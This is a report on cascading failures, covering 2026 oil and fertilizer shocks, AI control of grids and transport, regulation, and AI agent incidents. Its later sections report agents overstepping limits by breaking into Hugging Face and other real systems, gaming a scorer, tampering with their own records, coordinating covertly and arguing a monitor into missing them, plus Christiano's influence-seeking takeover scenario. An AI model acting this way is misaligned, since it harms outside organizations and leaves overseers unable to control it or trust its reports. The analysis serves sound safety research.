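From March to September, world oil output averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). The total loss was about 1.7 billion barrels, a fifth of what was in storage. Lower consumption between April and September offset nearly half of the loss, in part because some people could not afford fuel and went without it. By October supply exceeded demand again, though diesel was still short.

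The effect on food is still uncertain because fertilizer shortages reduce later harvests. *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the UN's food agency forecast the second-largest cereal harvest on record for 2026, but that the fertilizer disruption could raise food risks in 2027. In September, nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels, but phosphate was still scarce because factories lacked sulfur (IFPRI, *How are fertilizer markets coping*, 2026). In October, *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis* (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026) reported a UN official's warning about parts of Asia and Africa. On 19 November, the IEA still called the conflict the biggest threat to energy security in history (Euronews, *Iran conflict sparks historic energy security threat, IEA warns*, 2026).

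By early December 2026 the disruption had not caused a global banking crisis or a worldwide food shortage. Supporters of the theory can argue that large oil stocks kept the stress below the system's capacity to cope. That explanation fits the theory but not the forecast by Homer-Dixon and colleagues, who expected oil to become scarcer and markets to have little slack.

### How connection both spreads and absorbs shocks

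Homer-Dixon and colleagues accept that connections also help with repairs by bringing supplies from places that still have them. Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate both effects with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each less likely to fall, but if they do fall, all 100 fall at once.

Sharing food reserves helps under some conditions. Suppose ten countries each hold 10 units of food in reserve, and a country loses 50 units when its harvest fails.

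| Failed harvests | Reserves kept separate | Reserves shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | One country is 40 units short | Nobody is short |
| Two | Two countries are 40 units short each | Nobody is short, but the reserves are gone |
| Three | Three countries are 40 units short each | All ten countries are 5 units short |

After three failures, sharing has spread the shortage to every country but cut the total from 120 units to 50. This is usually better for food or oil, because people can ration a small shortage. It may be worse for a system that stops altogether when supply falls slightly short. An electricity grid can fail this way if operators do not shed load in time, so it also needs links that relays can cut, as they did at Spain's borders.

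Sharing also depends on willingness, and countries that ban exports in a crisis stop sharing just when others need it. Das, in *Disruptions across Strait of Hormuz, Black Sea and alternative routes*, reports that simultaneous disruptions on several sea routes in 2026 hit import-dependent countries hardest. A surplus elsewhere was of limited use to them without affordable transport.

### What would count against the theory

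Homer-Dixon and colleagues give no units for stress or for the capacity to cope, so nobody can calculate in advance when the ratio of stress to capacity will exceed one. They also give no probability of a joint crisis. Since stresses may add up or multiply, and almost every system is under some stress, a researcher can make nearly any crisis fit the theory afterwards.

Their choice of cases makes this worse. They picked two crises that had already happened, and their definition counts only events that caused significant harm, so it leaves out similar stresses that did not. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that other researchers have applied the three processes to the collapse of Bronze Age societies around 1200 BC. This suggests the processes describe crises in general, and it weakens the claim that the pattern is new.

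Critics who think the theory is too pessimistic argue that crises often lead to innovation. Homer-Dixon and colleagues reply that humanity is in a race between its growing problems and its improving ability to solve them, and that nobody can be sure of the result. This reply is reasonable, but it is compatible with any outcome. *Global Polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2023) continued the work under a new name. The term "polycrisis" has also met a backlash, which Homer-Dixon acknowledges.

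The 2015 paper proposes listing the crises of the past century to look for trends. A better test would start from shocks, such as every sudden loss of more than 5% of the world's supply of oil, grain or computer chips, whether or not a crisis followed. Researchers would record the size of stocks, the number of suppliers and the amount of capital banks held before each shock. If the theory is right, shocks should spread to a second system more often as connections and uniformity increase, and recovery should take longer. Evidence against the theory would include shocks spreading no more often than before, or the most connected regions recovering faster even from the largest shocks. The strongest evidence against it would be a large shock that stayed within one system even though food, oil and bank reserves were all low when it struck.

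## How far AI controls infrastructure today

A flaw in an AI model can cut off electricity or water only if the model influences how equipment operates. Reports that a utility "uses AI" seldom make clear how much authority the AI has, so it helps to distinguish three levels.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Forecasts or recommends | Decide, then act themselves |
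| Approval | Prepares an action and carries it out once someone agrees | Approve or refuse each action |
| Autonomous action | Acts on equipment by itself | Watch, and step in if something looks wrong |

None of these levels applies to older automation, although it often acts faster than AI and without human approval. Relays disconnected Spanish solar plants in April 2025 without anyone approving it, and driverless metro trains have run on fixed control software for decades. Engineers wrote the rules for both, so they can check in advance what the equipment will do at a given voltage or signal. An AI model's behaviour comes largely from training data, which makes it harder to predict in unfamiliar situations. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems therefore struggle with cascading failures, which fall outside the assumptions used in their training.

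The boundary between AI and older automation is blurred. Stiasny, Mirz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Netzleittechnik*, a German study of AI in grid control, that mathematicians count even long-established regression methods as AI. The levels also describe formal authority, which can differ from influence, since an advisory tool is in effect in control if the operator accepts every recommendation.

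### Deployments in four sectors

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a public register of AI in infrastructure, so the examples below are ones that companies chose to publicize.

| Sector | Deployment | What the AI does | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Swissgrid, Switzerland | Orders reserve power to balance the grid | Autonomous action |
| Electricity | TenneT, Netherlands | Recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines | Advice |
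| Water | Southern Water, England | Warns staff of likely sewer blockages | Advice |
| Telecommunications | Deutsche Telekom, Germany | Finds problems in the mobile network and can correct some of them | Autonomous action, by the company's description |
| Transport | Google's Green Light, several cities | Suggests timings for traffic lights | Advice |
| Transport | Waymo, several American cities | Drives taxis | Autonomous action, with approval in some unusual situations |

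AI's role in infrastructure is best documented for electricity grids. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a tool at the grid operator TenneT that searches a huge number of possible ways to reconnect lines and recommends some to operators for the same or the next day. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a 2025 thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports that the first AI tools in the control rooms of high-voltage grids still only assist operators. NESO, the British grid operator, found that tools for choosing how to connect lines were partly developed and in operation at 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. Not all of these tools use AI, and NESO considers the technology immature.

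OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* lists uses of AI in American infrastructure, ranging from dashboards to real-time load management and, recently, groups of AI agents that support decisions. The list shows that AI is spreading, but a load management tool could belong to any of the three levels.

Evidence from the other sectors is thinner. Deutsche Telekom announced its network agent with Google in 2025 but did not make clear which corrections would need human approval. Telecommunications companies rate their own autonomy on an industry scale from 0 to 5, and China Mobile aimed to reach level 4 by 2025. Outsiders cannot easily check these ratings. There are few public examples of AI controlling pumps or valves by itself at water utilities, which may mean that few utilities allow it or that few disclose it.

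Waymo's driverless taxis are a small part of any city's transport, but a blackout has already disrupted them. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, and by the company's count they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and so many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed. Stationary cars added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended its service.

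The incident exposes a weakness in the approval level. A few people can supervise many machines if the machines need help at different times, but in a blackout all the machines need help at once. A water company whose staff approve actions at hundreds of pumping stations could face the same backlog of requests.

### Swissgrid's autopilot

Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, has given AI more control than most operators have. Electricity companies submit plans for how much they will produce and use, but clouds, faulty forecasts and power station failures make the actual amounts differ. Swissgrid then pays power stations to raise or lower their output. It has three kinds of reserve for this, and its February 2026 roadmap shows that AI controls only the slowest.

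| Reserve | What triggers it | Time to full response |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Each plant's own measurement of frequency | 30 seconds |
| Secondary | An automatic signal from Swissgrid every second | 5 minutes |
| Tertiary | The AI autopilot, or an operator | 10 minutes, after at least 2.5 minutes' notice |

The autopilot uses a machine learning model, trained on two years of data, to forecast the coming imbalance between supply and demand. An optimization program then compares the prices of the available reserves and orders the cheapest suitable mix. The aim is to use tertiary reserves before an imbalance develops, which saves the more expensive secondary reserves for critical situations.

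Operators began using the software as an advisory tool in May 2024. They were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took too much time on a busy shift. Managers brought interns into the control room to help increase its use (Swissgrid, 2026). In spring 2025 the company let the software place orders by itself, mainly because the human step was slow. Other operators with useful but time-consuming tools will probably feel the same pressure to remove that step.

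Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), a presentation to electricity companies, reports that the autopilot accounts for 96% of activations and that the average error in forecasting the imbalance fell from 81 to 51 megawatts. Swissgrid projected that reserve energy would cost €198 million a year with the autopilot and €256 million with human operators. Actual savings may be smaller, since Swissinfo reported €20 million for 2025, whereas eight months at the projected rate would have saved about €39 million.

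The autopilot also takes more risk. It orders more power in advance, so it sometimes has to order the opposite a little later, and such reversals rose by about a tenth. Swissgrid calls this approach riskier but economically optimal, and better forecasts make the added risk acceptable.

Several things limit the damage the autopilot could do. It can order only what power stations have offered, in blocks that until recently had to be between 5 and 100 MW. Orders take minutes to have their full effect, and the secondary and primary reserves correct errors automatically in the meantime. The largest Swiss imbalance in the first half of 2025 was 959 MW. An error of that size would be expensive, but well within the 3,000 MW that continental Europe's fastest reserves can cover. If four countries used the same software and it made the same error in all of them at once, the total could exceed 3,000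 MW, and the fastest reserves could not cover it all, at least until slower reserves responded.

A change in pricing could lead the model to order the wrong amount of power. Until the end of 2025, Swissgrid charged companies for deviating from their plans even when the deviation helped the grid. Since January 2026 it has rewarded helpful deviations, so companies have a reason to correct an imbalance themselves. If the autopilot forecasts a shortage of 300 MW and orders 300 MW, but companies notice the shortage too and supply an extra 200 MW, the grid ends up with 200 MW too much. Before the change, Swissgrid warned that its model could not predict these reactions because its training data came from the old pricing system. It planned to combine the model with another trained on recent data, and to add alarms and joint training for staff.

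If Swissgrid switched the autopilot off, operators would presumably choose the tertiary reserves themselves, as they did before 2025. The faster reserves do not depend on the autopilot and would keep working. The immediate effects would be higher costs and a heavier workload, not a blackout. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* says that staff keep an overview of the grid while the AI works, but it does not say how often they practise working without it. Staff who make only 4% of the activations may get slower at the task.

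VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, holds that automated grid operation always needs a fallback. This can be a safe operating state, a second automatic system or trained staff who take over. Swissgrid has a second automatic system and, for now, trained staff.

### Whether adoption is outrunning safeguards

The broadest recent warning is *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 3 December. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards now, before changing course becomes too difficult or expensive.

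They also write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, while AI itself needs electricity, water, data centres and communications. This could create a loop like the one between gas and electricity in Texas in 2021. If engineers needed an AI tool to restart a grid, and the tool ran in a data centre that had lost power, neither could start without the other. Backup generators would break the loop for as long as their fuel lasted, and a copy of the tool in the control room would avoid it altogether.

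The comparison with the internet is persuasive, because utilities connected their systems to it one at a time, each for a sensible reason. The claim that AI is becoming essential to the grid is harder to confirm. Most publicly documented control-room tools only make recommendations to operators, and even Swissgrid could balance its grid without AI at a higher cost. But Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace workers gradually and leave people fewer chances to intervene. If that happens, tools that operators can do without today could become impossible to replace.

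Similar warnings also come from people who sell the remedy. Lee (2026), whose company Dragos sells security monitoring for industrial equipment, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring the security of their equipment. He could still be right, but his article is weaker evidence than a count of unmonitored systems would be.

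### What researchers have not yet studied

The August 2026 review by Thapa and colleagues gives some idea of how much evidence exists. They searched for work on AI and infrastructure security from January 2015 to January 2026, including government and industry reports. They screened 250 records, kept 226, and examined them with fifty questions in five groups. A source could count in more than one group.

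The sources are spread very unevenly across subjects. New capabilities for attackers and defenders accounted for 157 sources, ways to tamper with AI before or during its use for 65, the loss of human control for 40, and organizations' ability to respond for 35. Only 23 dealt with how AI failures spread from one system to another, the subject that matters most for a civilization-scale failure. Thapa and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of observing such cascades. They warn that the counts show what people have written about, not how often anything happens, and that sorting the sources required judgment.

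They identify six open problems, which amount to these questions:

- How can researchers test AI under realistic conditions, with old equipment, incomplete data and little time to intervene?
- How can an AI assistant show that its advice rests on current and authorized documents?
- How can an operator trace every model, dataset and update it depends on, and remove a bad one?
- Which automatic limits would keep an AI system within safe bounds while it runs?
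- How can operators restrict an AI's authority so that staff can see and reverse what it does?
- Who coordinates the response when a shared model fails at many organizations?

The last question differs most from ordinary engineering questions because no single operator can answer it. If a model failed at fifty utilities, its supplier would need to know which utilities used it and for what, and the utilities would need to know whether to switch it off.

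Thapa and colleagues also propose measuring safety by how long it takes from the first unsafe action until someone has contained it. Operators need to know this, but researchers usually report how accurately a system detects a problem instead. Even a perfect alarm in the last 27 seconds before the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed would not have saved them if a person had then needed a minute to decide what to do.

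### Gartner's forecast for 2028

The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. Its analyst Wam Voster expects the cause to be an ordinary mistake, such as a flawed update or a misplaced decimal point. In Gartner's example, a model that forecasts electricity demand misclassifies normal demand as instability and cuts power to whole regions.

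The mechanism is plausible, but Gartner's announcement gives no probability or method. The wording is also vague. "Shut down" could mean an hour-long regional power cut or a week-long national one, and the G20 includes most of the world's large economies, so a single accident in any of them might count. Gartner also has a commercial interest in the warning, because it sells advice to the executives it is addressing.

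Such predictions are hard to check. In 2021 Gartner predicted that by 2025 attackers would have used operational technology to harm or kill people. In January 2024 malicious software cut off heating to about 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, for two days in freezing weather. Nobody has confirmed a death from such an attack, so whether the prediction came true depends on what counts as harm.

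Gartner's advice is more useful than the date it predicts. It recommends an override that only authorized staff can use, tests on a detailed simulation of the plant before any change, and a quick way to undo changes. An override would be of limited use during a fast cascade of failures, but it would help with a slow error such as a wrong forecast.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

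Rules for AI in operational technology are mostly voluntary in the United States, while the binding European ones are still taking effect.

| Measure | Date | Binding? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Homeland Security framework | November 2024 | No | Suggested duties for AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | April 2025 | Yes, in Montana | A risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure |
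| Principles for AI in operational technology, from American, Australian and other agencies | December 2025 | No | Trained staff, a clear reason for using AI, human oversight and fail-safes |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Applicable since October 2024 | Yes, through national laws | Cybersecurity and incident reporting, with or without AI |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, in stages | Yes | Strict duties for "high-risk" systems |

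The December 2025 principles are the most specific to control equipment, and advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions for it. But Thapa and colleagues find that such guidance offers operators limited help with old equipment, plants that can never stop, and models that only the vendor can change. In November 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, with 18 recommendations for Congress and the administration, after roundtables with nearly 70 participants.

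The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must manage risks, keep records and allow people to oversee and stop the systems. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

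The term "safety component" may leave a large gap in what the act covers. The act's preamble describes these components as protecting infrastructure or people without being necessary for the system to function, and gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example. An AI that balances a grid every day might not qualify, even though its failure could do more harm. Stiasny and colleagues, writing for grid companies and manufacturers, say it is unclear whether every use in critical infrastructure counts as high-risk. Although they also worry about too much regulation, they recommend starting with low-risk uses and leaving the final decision to qualified staff. Swissgrid, which is outside the EU, no longer has staff make the final decision on each order.

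### Which claims describe the present

Warnings about AI-driven cascades often mix things that have happened with things that could.

| Claim | Status at the end of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts on infrastructure without approval | Present, for a few narrow tasks | Swissgrid's reserves, Waymo's cars |
| Many AI-run machines have trouble in the same event | Present, on the scale of a city | San Francisco in December 2025 |
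| AI and other market participants overcorrect for each other | Expected, but without known serious harm | Swissgrid's warning about its 2026 prices |
| One faulty AI model disables many utilities at once | Future | No well-documented case, though ordinary software did similar damage in the CrowdStrike failure |
| An AI failure cascades across several sectors and countries | Future | A plausible mechanism, with little research |
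| Staff can no longer run a grid without AI | Future | Most control-room tools still only advise |

AI already helps attackers plan, and AI agents entered the systems of outside organizations in 2026, but neither has caused failures to cascade through a country's essential services. Predictions of larger failures could come true without any new invention if many utilities bought the same automated control system, connected it to faster equipment and stopped training people to do the same work. Outsiders might not notice these changes, because the AI Act would require high-risk systems in critical infrastructure to be registered nationally instead of in the EU's public database.

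## AI agents that cross between organizations and sectors

Most AI in infrastructure still does one narrow job at one company. AI agents could change this, because a single agent can work in several systems and thousands of agents can run on the same model. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to. No essential service failed, but the agents crossed boundaries that usually keep failures small.

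### Four boundaries

Past failures have often stopped at one of four boundaries.

| Boundary | How it has limited failures | How AI agents could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate organizations | When Rogers failed in 2022, Canadian shops could still take credit cards, which relied on other companies | An agent that works for many companies may hold login details for all of them |
| Separate networks | Relays cut Spain's links to France before the collapse could spread | An agent that needs data from two networks becomes a link between them |
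| Different software | Many power station controllers did not use the year, so the year 2000 fault did not affect them | Agents built on one model may share its blind spots, whatever equipment they run |
| Human delay | Irish shopkeepers judged each cheque in 1970, so bad debts could spread only as fast as people accepted them | Agents can act within seconds and pass instructions to thousands of others |

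One agent with broad access poses a different problem from many agents built on the same model. If a water company lets an agent handle billing, maintenance and pump controls, a mistake in a billing record could lead the agent to shut off a pump. The company could prevent this by limiting the agent's access. Limiting access helps less against a common-mode failure, in which agents at many companies make the same error because they run on the same model.

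When agents communicate, these problems can combine. If one agent finds a way into a system and shares it with the others, they all have it too.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

While testing how well its models could hack, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. It unintentionally gave some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

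These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that make them. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI later confirmed the number of agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

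The agents broke into another company mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get credit for impossible tasks. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and they were trying to get around that check. OpenAI had not set one up.

Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. METR found that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. One agent coordinated much of the earlier work and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents gave up their chance of passing the test to gather information for the others.

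This is the best evidence so far that many agents can misbehave together. It does not show how much sharing a model contributed to the misbehavior, because the agents were also reading the same messages. They ran on two OpenAI models, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the message board.

### Missed warnings

In its own technical report, OpenAI describes several signs of trouble before the attack.

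| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, but they decide not to stop it |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents brings down an internal software service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after making repairs |
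| 8 July | Agents begin exchanging messages by a new route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the last day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI receives an alert, traces the attack to its own agents and discloses this |

OpenAI staff had weeks to act, but the managers who handled incidents did not see why the messages mattered. Having time to respond only helps if people recognize the problem soon enough to use it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the company learned of the break-in about a week after it happened, and that a similar delay could be more serious if the target were a bank or hospital.

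The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private collections of code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they also reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models or datasets. Many other organizations download those files, so tampering with them could have spread the damage much further. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or services.

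The outage of 4 July was the closest the agents came to causing an infrastructure failure. The service was an internal tool that the public did not use, and nobody has suggested that the agents meant to bring it down. But the outage shows that agents can overload a shared service just by using it heavily.

OpenAI's monitoring did not end the attack. Many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, stopped around 12 July for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The attack might have done more damage if the runs had continued.

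METR's findings have limits. The records were so long that its investigators relied heavily on AI to read them, and some activity was missing from the records. OpenAI set the dates and could remove confidential information, though METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important without saying so. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, so we cannot conclude from their findings that the agents would have spared a hospital.

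### Claude models in real systems

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three on 30 July, and the company's fuller account in September added a fourth.

All four incidents happened during hacking tests from the same outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but the partner's test environment was connected by mistake. The incidents involved four models in seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and then reached a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the test's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted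 records.

Detection was slow here too. The fourth incident took place in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did and wrote) had missed it. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Unlike in OpenAI's incidents, each run here involved a single copy of a model with no contact with other agents, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. Another difference is that the models had been instructed to attack something, though not the systems they entered. Anthropic still considers their behaviour misaligned because they disregarded evidence that the systems were real and kept pursuing the task even when it could cause harm.

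One model stopped once it identified its target as real. But when researchers replayed the case from earlier points, it continued the attack most of the time. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5.

METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

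These cases show that AI agents can enter other organizations' systems without being instructed to, and that their developers may not notice for days or months. None of the cases interrupted electricity, water, payments or health care. The agents were also working on hacking tasks with the usual safeguards switched off, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. An agent at a power company would normally have a much more harmless task, but it might also have direct access to equipment, which the test agents lacked.

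### How a shared cause changes the odds

A calculation with invented numbers shows why people worry about shared models. Suppose a country has ten essential sectors, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Such a failure would not be expected even once in the lifetime of the universe.

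Now suppose that each sector still has a 1% chance of failing each year, but 5% of that risk comes from one shared cause that always disables all ten, such as a faulty update to a model they all use. The yearly chance of losing every sector is then 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

The result depends most on the assumption that the shared fault always disables every sector. The next table relaxes this assumption by giving each sector an independent chance of escaping the fault, while keeping the shared cause at 5% of each sector's risk.

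| Chance that the shared fault disables any given sector | Yearly chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 90% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in a million |
| 20% | About 1 in 3 billion |
| No shared fault | 1 in 10²⁰ |

Cutting the shared cause's part of each sector's risk from 5% to 2.5% would only halve the chance in the top row, to 1 in 4,000. Making some sectors able to withstand the fault therefore does far more to prevent a total failure than making the fault somewhat rarer.

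The assumption that sectors fail independently is unrealistic even without AI. Water, phones and payments all depend on electricity, and one storm can damage several of them, so comparing 1 in 2,000 with 10⁻²⁰ greatly exaggerates the risk that AI would add. The calculation also ignores how long failures last and covers only one country. If ten sectors there each failed for an afternoon, the disruption would be serious but not civilization-scale.

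The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025) argue that combining AI safety techniques works only to the extent that they fail in different circumstances. For example, when Anthropic tested new monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, one type that reads a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's arguments that nothing was real, so the monitor and the model failed for the same reason.

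### A smart grid run by interacting agents

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov of Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, considered what might happen if AI agents ran parts of an electricity system together. They were interested in emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of many agents and cannot be predicted from any one of them, so testing each agent separately would not reveal it.

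Their main example is a smart grid, in which software coordinates producers, consumers and electricity traders. It is a scenario that they constructed from existing research, not an experiment or a record of something that happened. They identify four patterns:

- Trading agents copy one another, which makes the market volatile.
- Agents keep prices high without ever agreeing to, which economists call tacit collusion.
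- Different kinds of agents interact in ways that make the market chaotic.
- Agents develop ways of communicating that nobody designed.

Three of the four patterns concern the market, so they would affect prices most directly. A market problem could still threaten supply, for example if thousands of batteries reacted to the same price by charging at once. The third pattern is a reason not to rely on variety alone, since agents from different suppliers may avoid a shared flaw and still interact badly. The fourth happened at OpenAI five months after the study appeared, though in a training system and not on a grid.

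Darius and colleagues write that a mistake in such a grid could cause a widespread blackout and bring society to a complete halt. The blackout is plausible, but it would not necessarily halt society. Spain and Portugal lost their entire mainland grids in 2025 and restored them within a day. A mistake by trading software would have to damage equipment or prevent a restart to do much worse.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulating risks

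*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how many smaller harms from AI could weaken society over the years, until a shock that it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. This would be slower than what people discussing AI and human extinction often imagine, which is one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control.

The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER" after its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In it, convincing fakes have made it hard to know what is true. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into two rival blocs. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids and communications.

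Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Markets that were already unstable collapse. People who no longer trust official information riot, which slows the recovery. Errors in other AI systems spread the disruption to health care and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

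One objection is that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity realistic and proposes monitoring each sector for signs that it is nearing a threshold and running computer simulations of how the harms interact.

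The reply about COVID-19 is only partly convincing. The pandemic showed that a crisis can spread quickly, but essential services mostly kept running, and fast spread does not make a loss permanent. The scenario also does not specify how much equipment the cyberattack destroys or how long the power stays off. If the transformers survived, crews could restore much of the supply within days. In Ukraine, crews restored power within hours after the cyberattacks of 2015 and 2016.

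The scenario is more persuasive about why recovery might be slow. Grid operators rely on neighbours, suppliers and a public that follows instructions, and years of distrust could make all three less reliable before a blackout began. The scenario resembles the theory of synchronous failure, with AI as the source of many of the stresses, and is just as hard to test.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

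*What failure looks like*, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano posted in March 2019, has two parts. In the first, AI becomes very good at achieving goals that people can measure, such as raising profits or reducing the number of reported crimes, but is much less useful for the things people actually care about. People gradually lose the ability to steer society.

The second part is about sudden breakdown. AI developers train systems by selecting those that perform well. Christiano worries that some of the selected systems will seek influence, because behaving well during training is a good way to get it. These systems would be useful and reliable as long as that served them.

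For Christiano, the danger comes when society depends on automated systems so heavily that it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". From then on, influence-seeking systems would have less incentive to act as intended. He expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few automated systems fail in response to a local shock and make it worse. More systems then face conditions unlike those of their training and fail too, and frightened people make further mistakes.

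The failure Christiano describes resembles an ordinary cascade, except that the AI systems that caused it are still there afterward, still seek influence, and are too capable for people to remove. People therefore can't just repair the equipment and switch it on again, as they can after a normal accident.

He also says that if companies fix every small failure promptly, there may be no medium-sized failure to alert people before the large one. According to the Washington Examiner, OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a warning, so perhaps this part of his forecast was too pessimistic.

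In the comments beneath the post, Christiano wrote that in his median outcome people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he does not present the scenario as the likely future. Another commenter, Wei Dai, worried that one vivid story could make readers forget the other ways AI might go wrong.

The incidents of 2026 support only part of Christiano's argument. OpenAI's agents misbehaved together, and some tampered with the records of their own actions on a small scale. But they were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. Neither company's agents were waiting for a moment when people could no longer recover. Christiano would not expect such waiting to be visible this early, which makes his hypothesis hard to refute.

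### What could stop these scenarios

Four defences apply to both scenarios, though not equally well.

**Limited permissions** restrict what an agent can do even if it misbehaves. Swissgrid's autopilot, for example, can only order reserves that power stations have offered. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, such limits would keep errors in hospital and communications software from spreading, but they would not restrict an attacker's own agents. In Christiano's scenario, they would slow the growth of AI influence. But systems that perform well tend to get more authority, as the autopilot did in 2025. Stated limits also do not always hold in practice. A service that many of OpenAI's agents shared, for example, gave them a way around their isolation.

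Varied suppliers reduce the chance that a single fault or attack affects every system. An attacker trying to black out three continents, for example, would have to defeat many kinds of equipment. Variety protects less against Christiano's scenario, because different companies train their models in similar ways and might produce the same hidden tendencies. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are some evidence of this, since models from both companies entered real systems while trying to complete a test.

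**Physical protection** works whatever an AI system is trying to do. A relay that no software can override will disconnect a generator before the generator destroys itself, and a mechanical valve can release pressure without a computer. Such devices helped the Spanish blackout spread, but they can keep a blackout from lasting months by saving equipment, provided crews can still operate it by hand. Physical protection is the strongest defense against the cyberattack Kasirzadeh describes. It would not be enough in the final stage of Christiano's scenario, when automated police and armies may no longer follow orders.

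AI that helps with detection and repair has already proved useful. Hugging Face first noticed the July attack with the help of AI, then used it to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own computers. A utility would need to have such a model ready before an attack.

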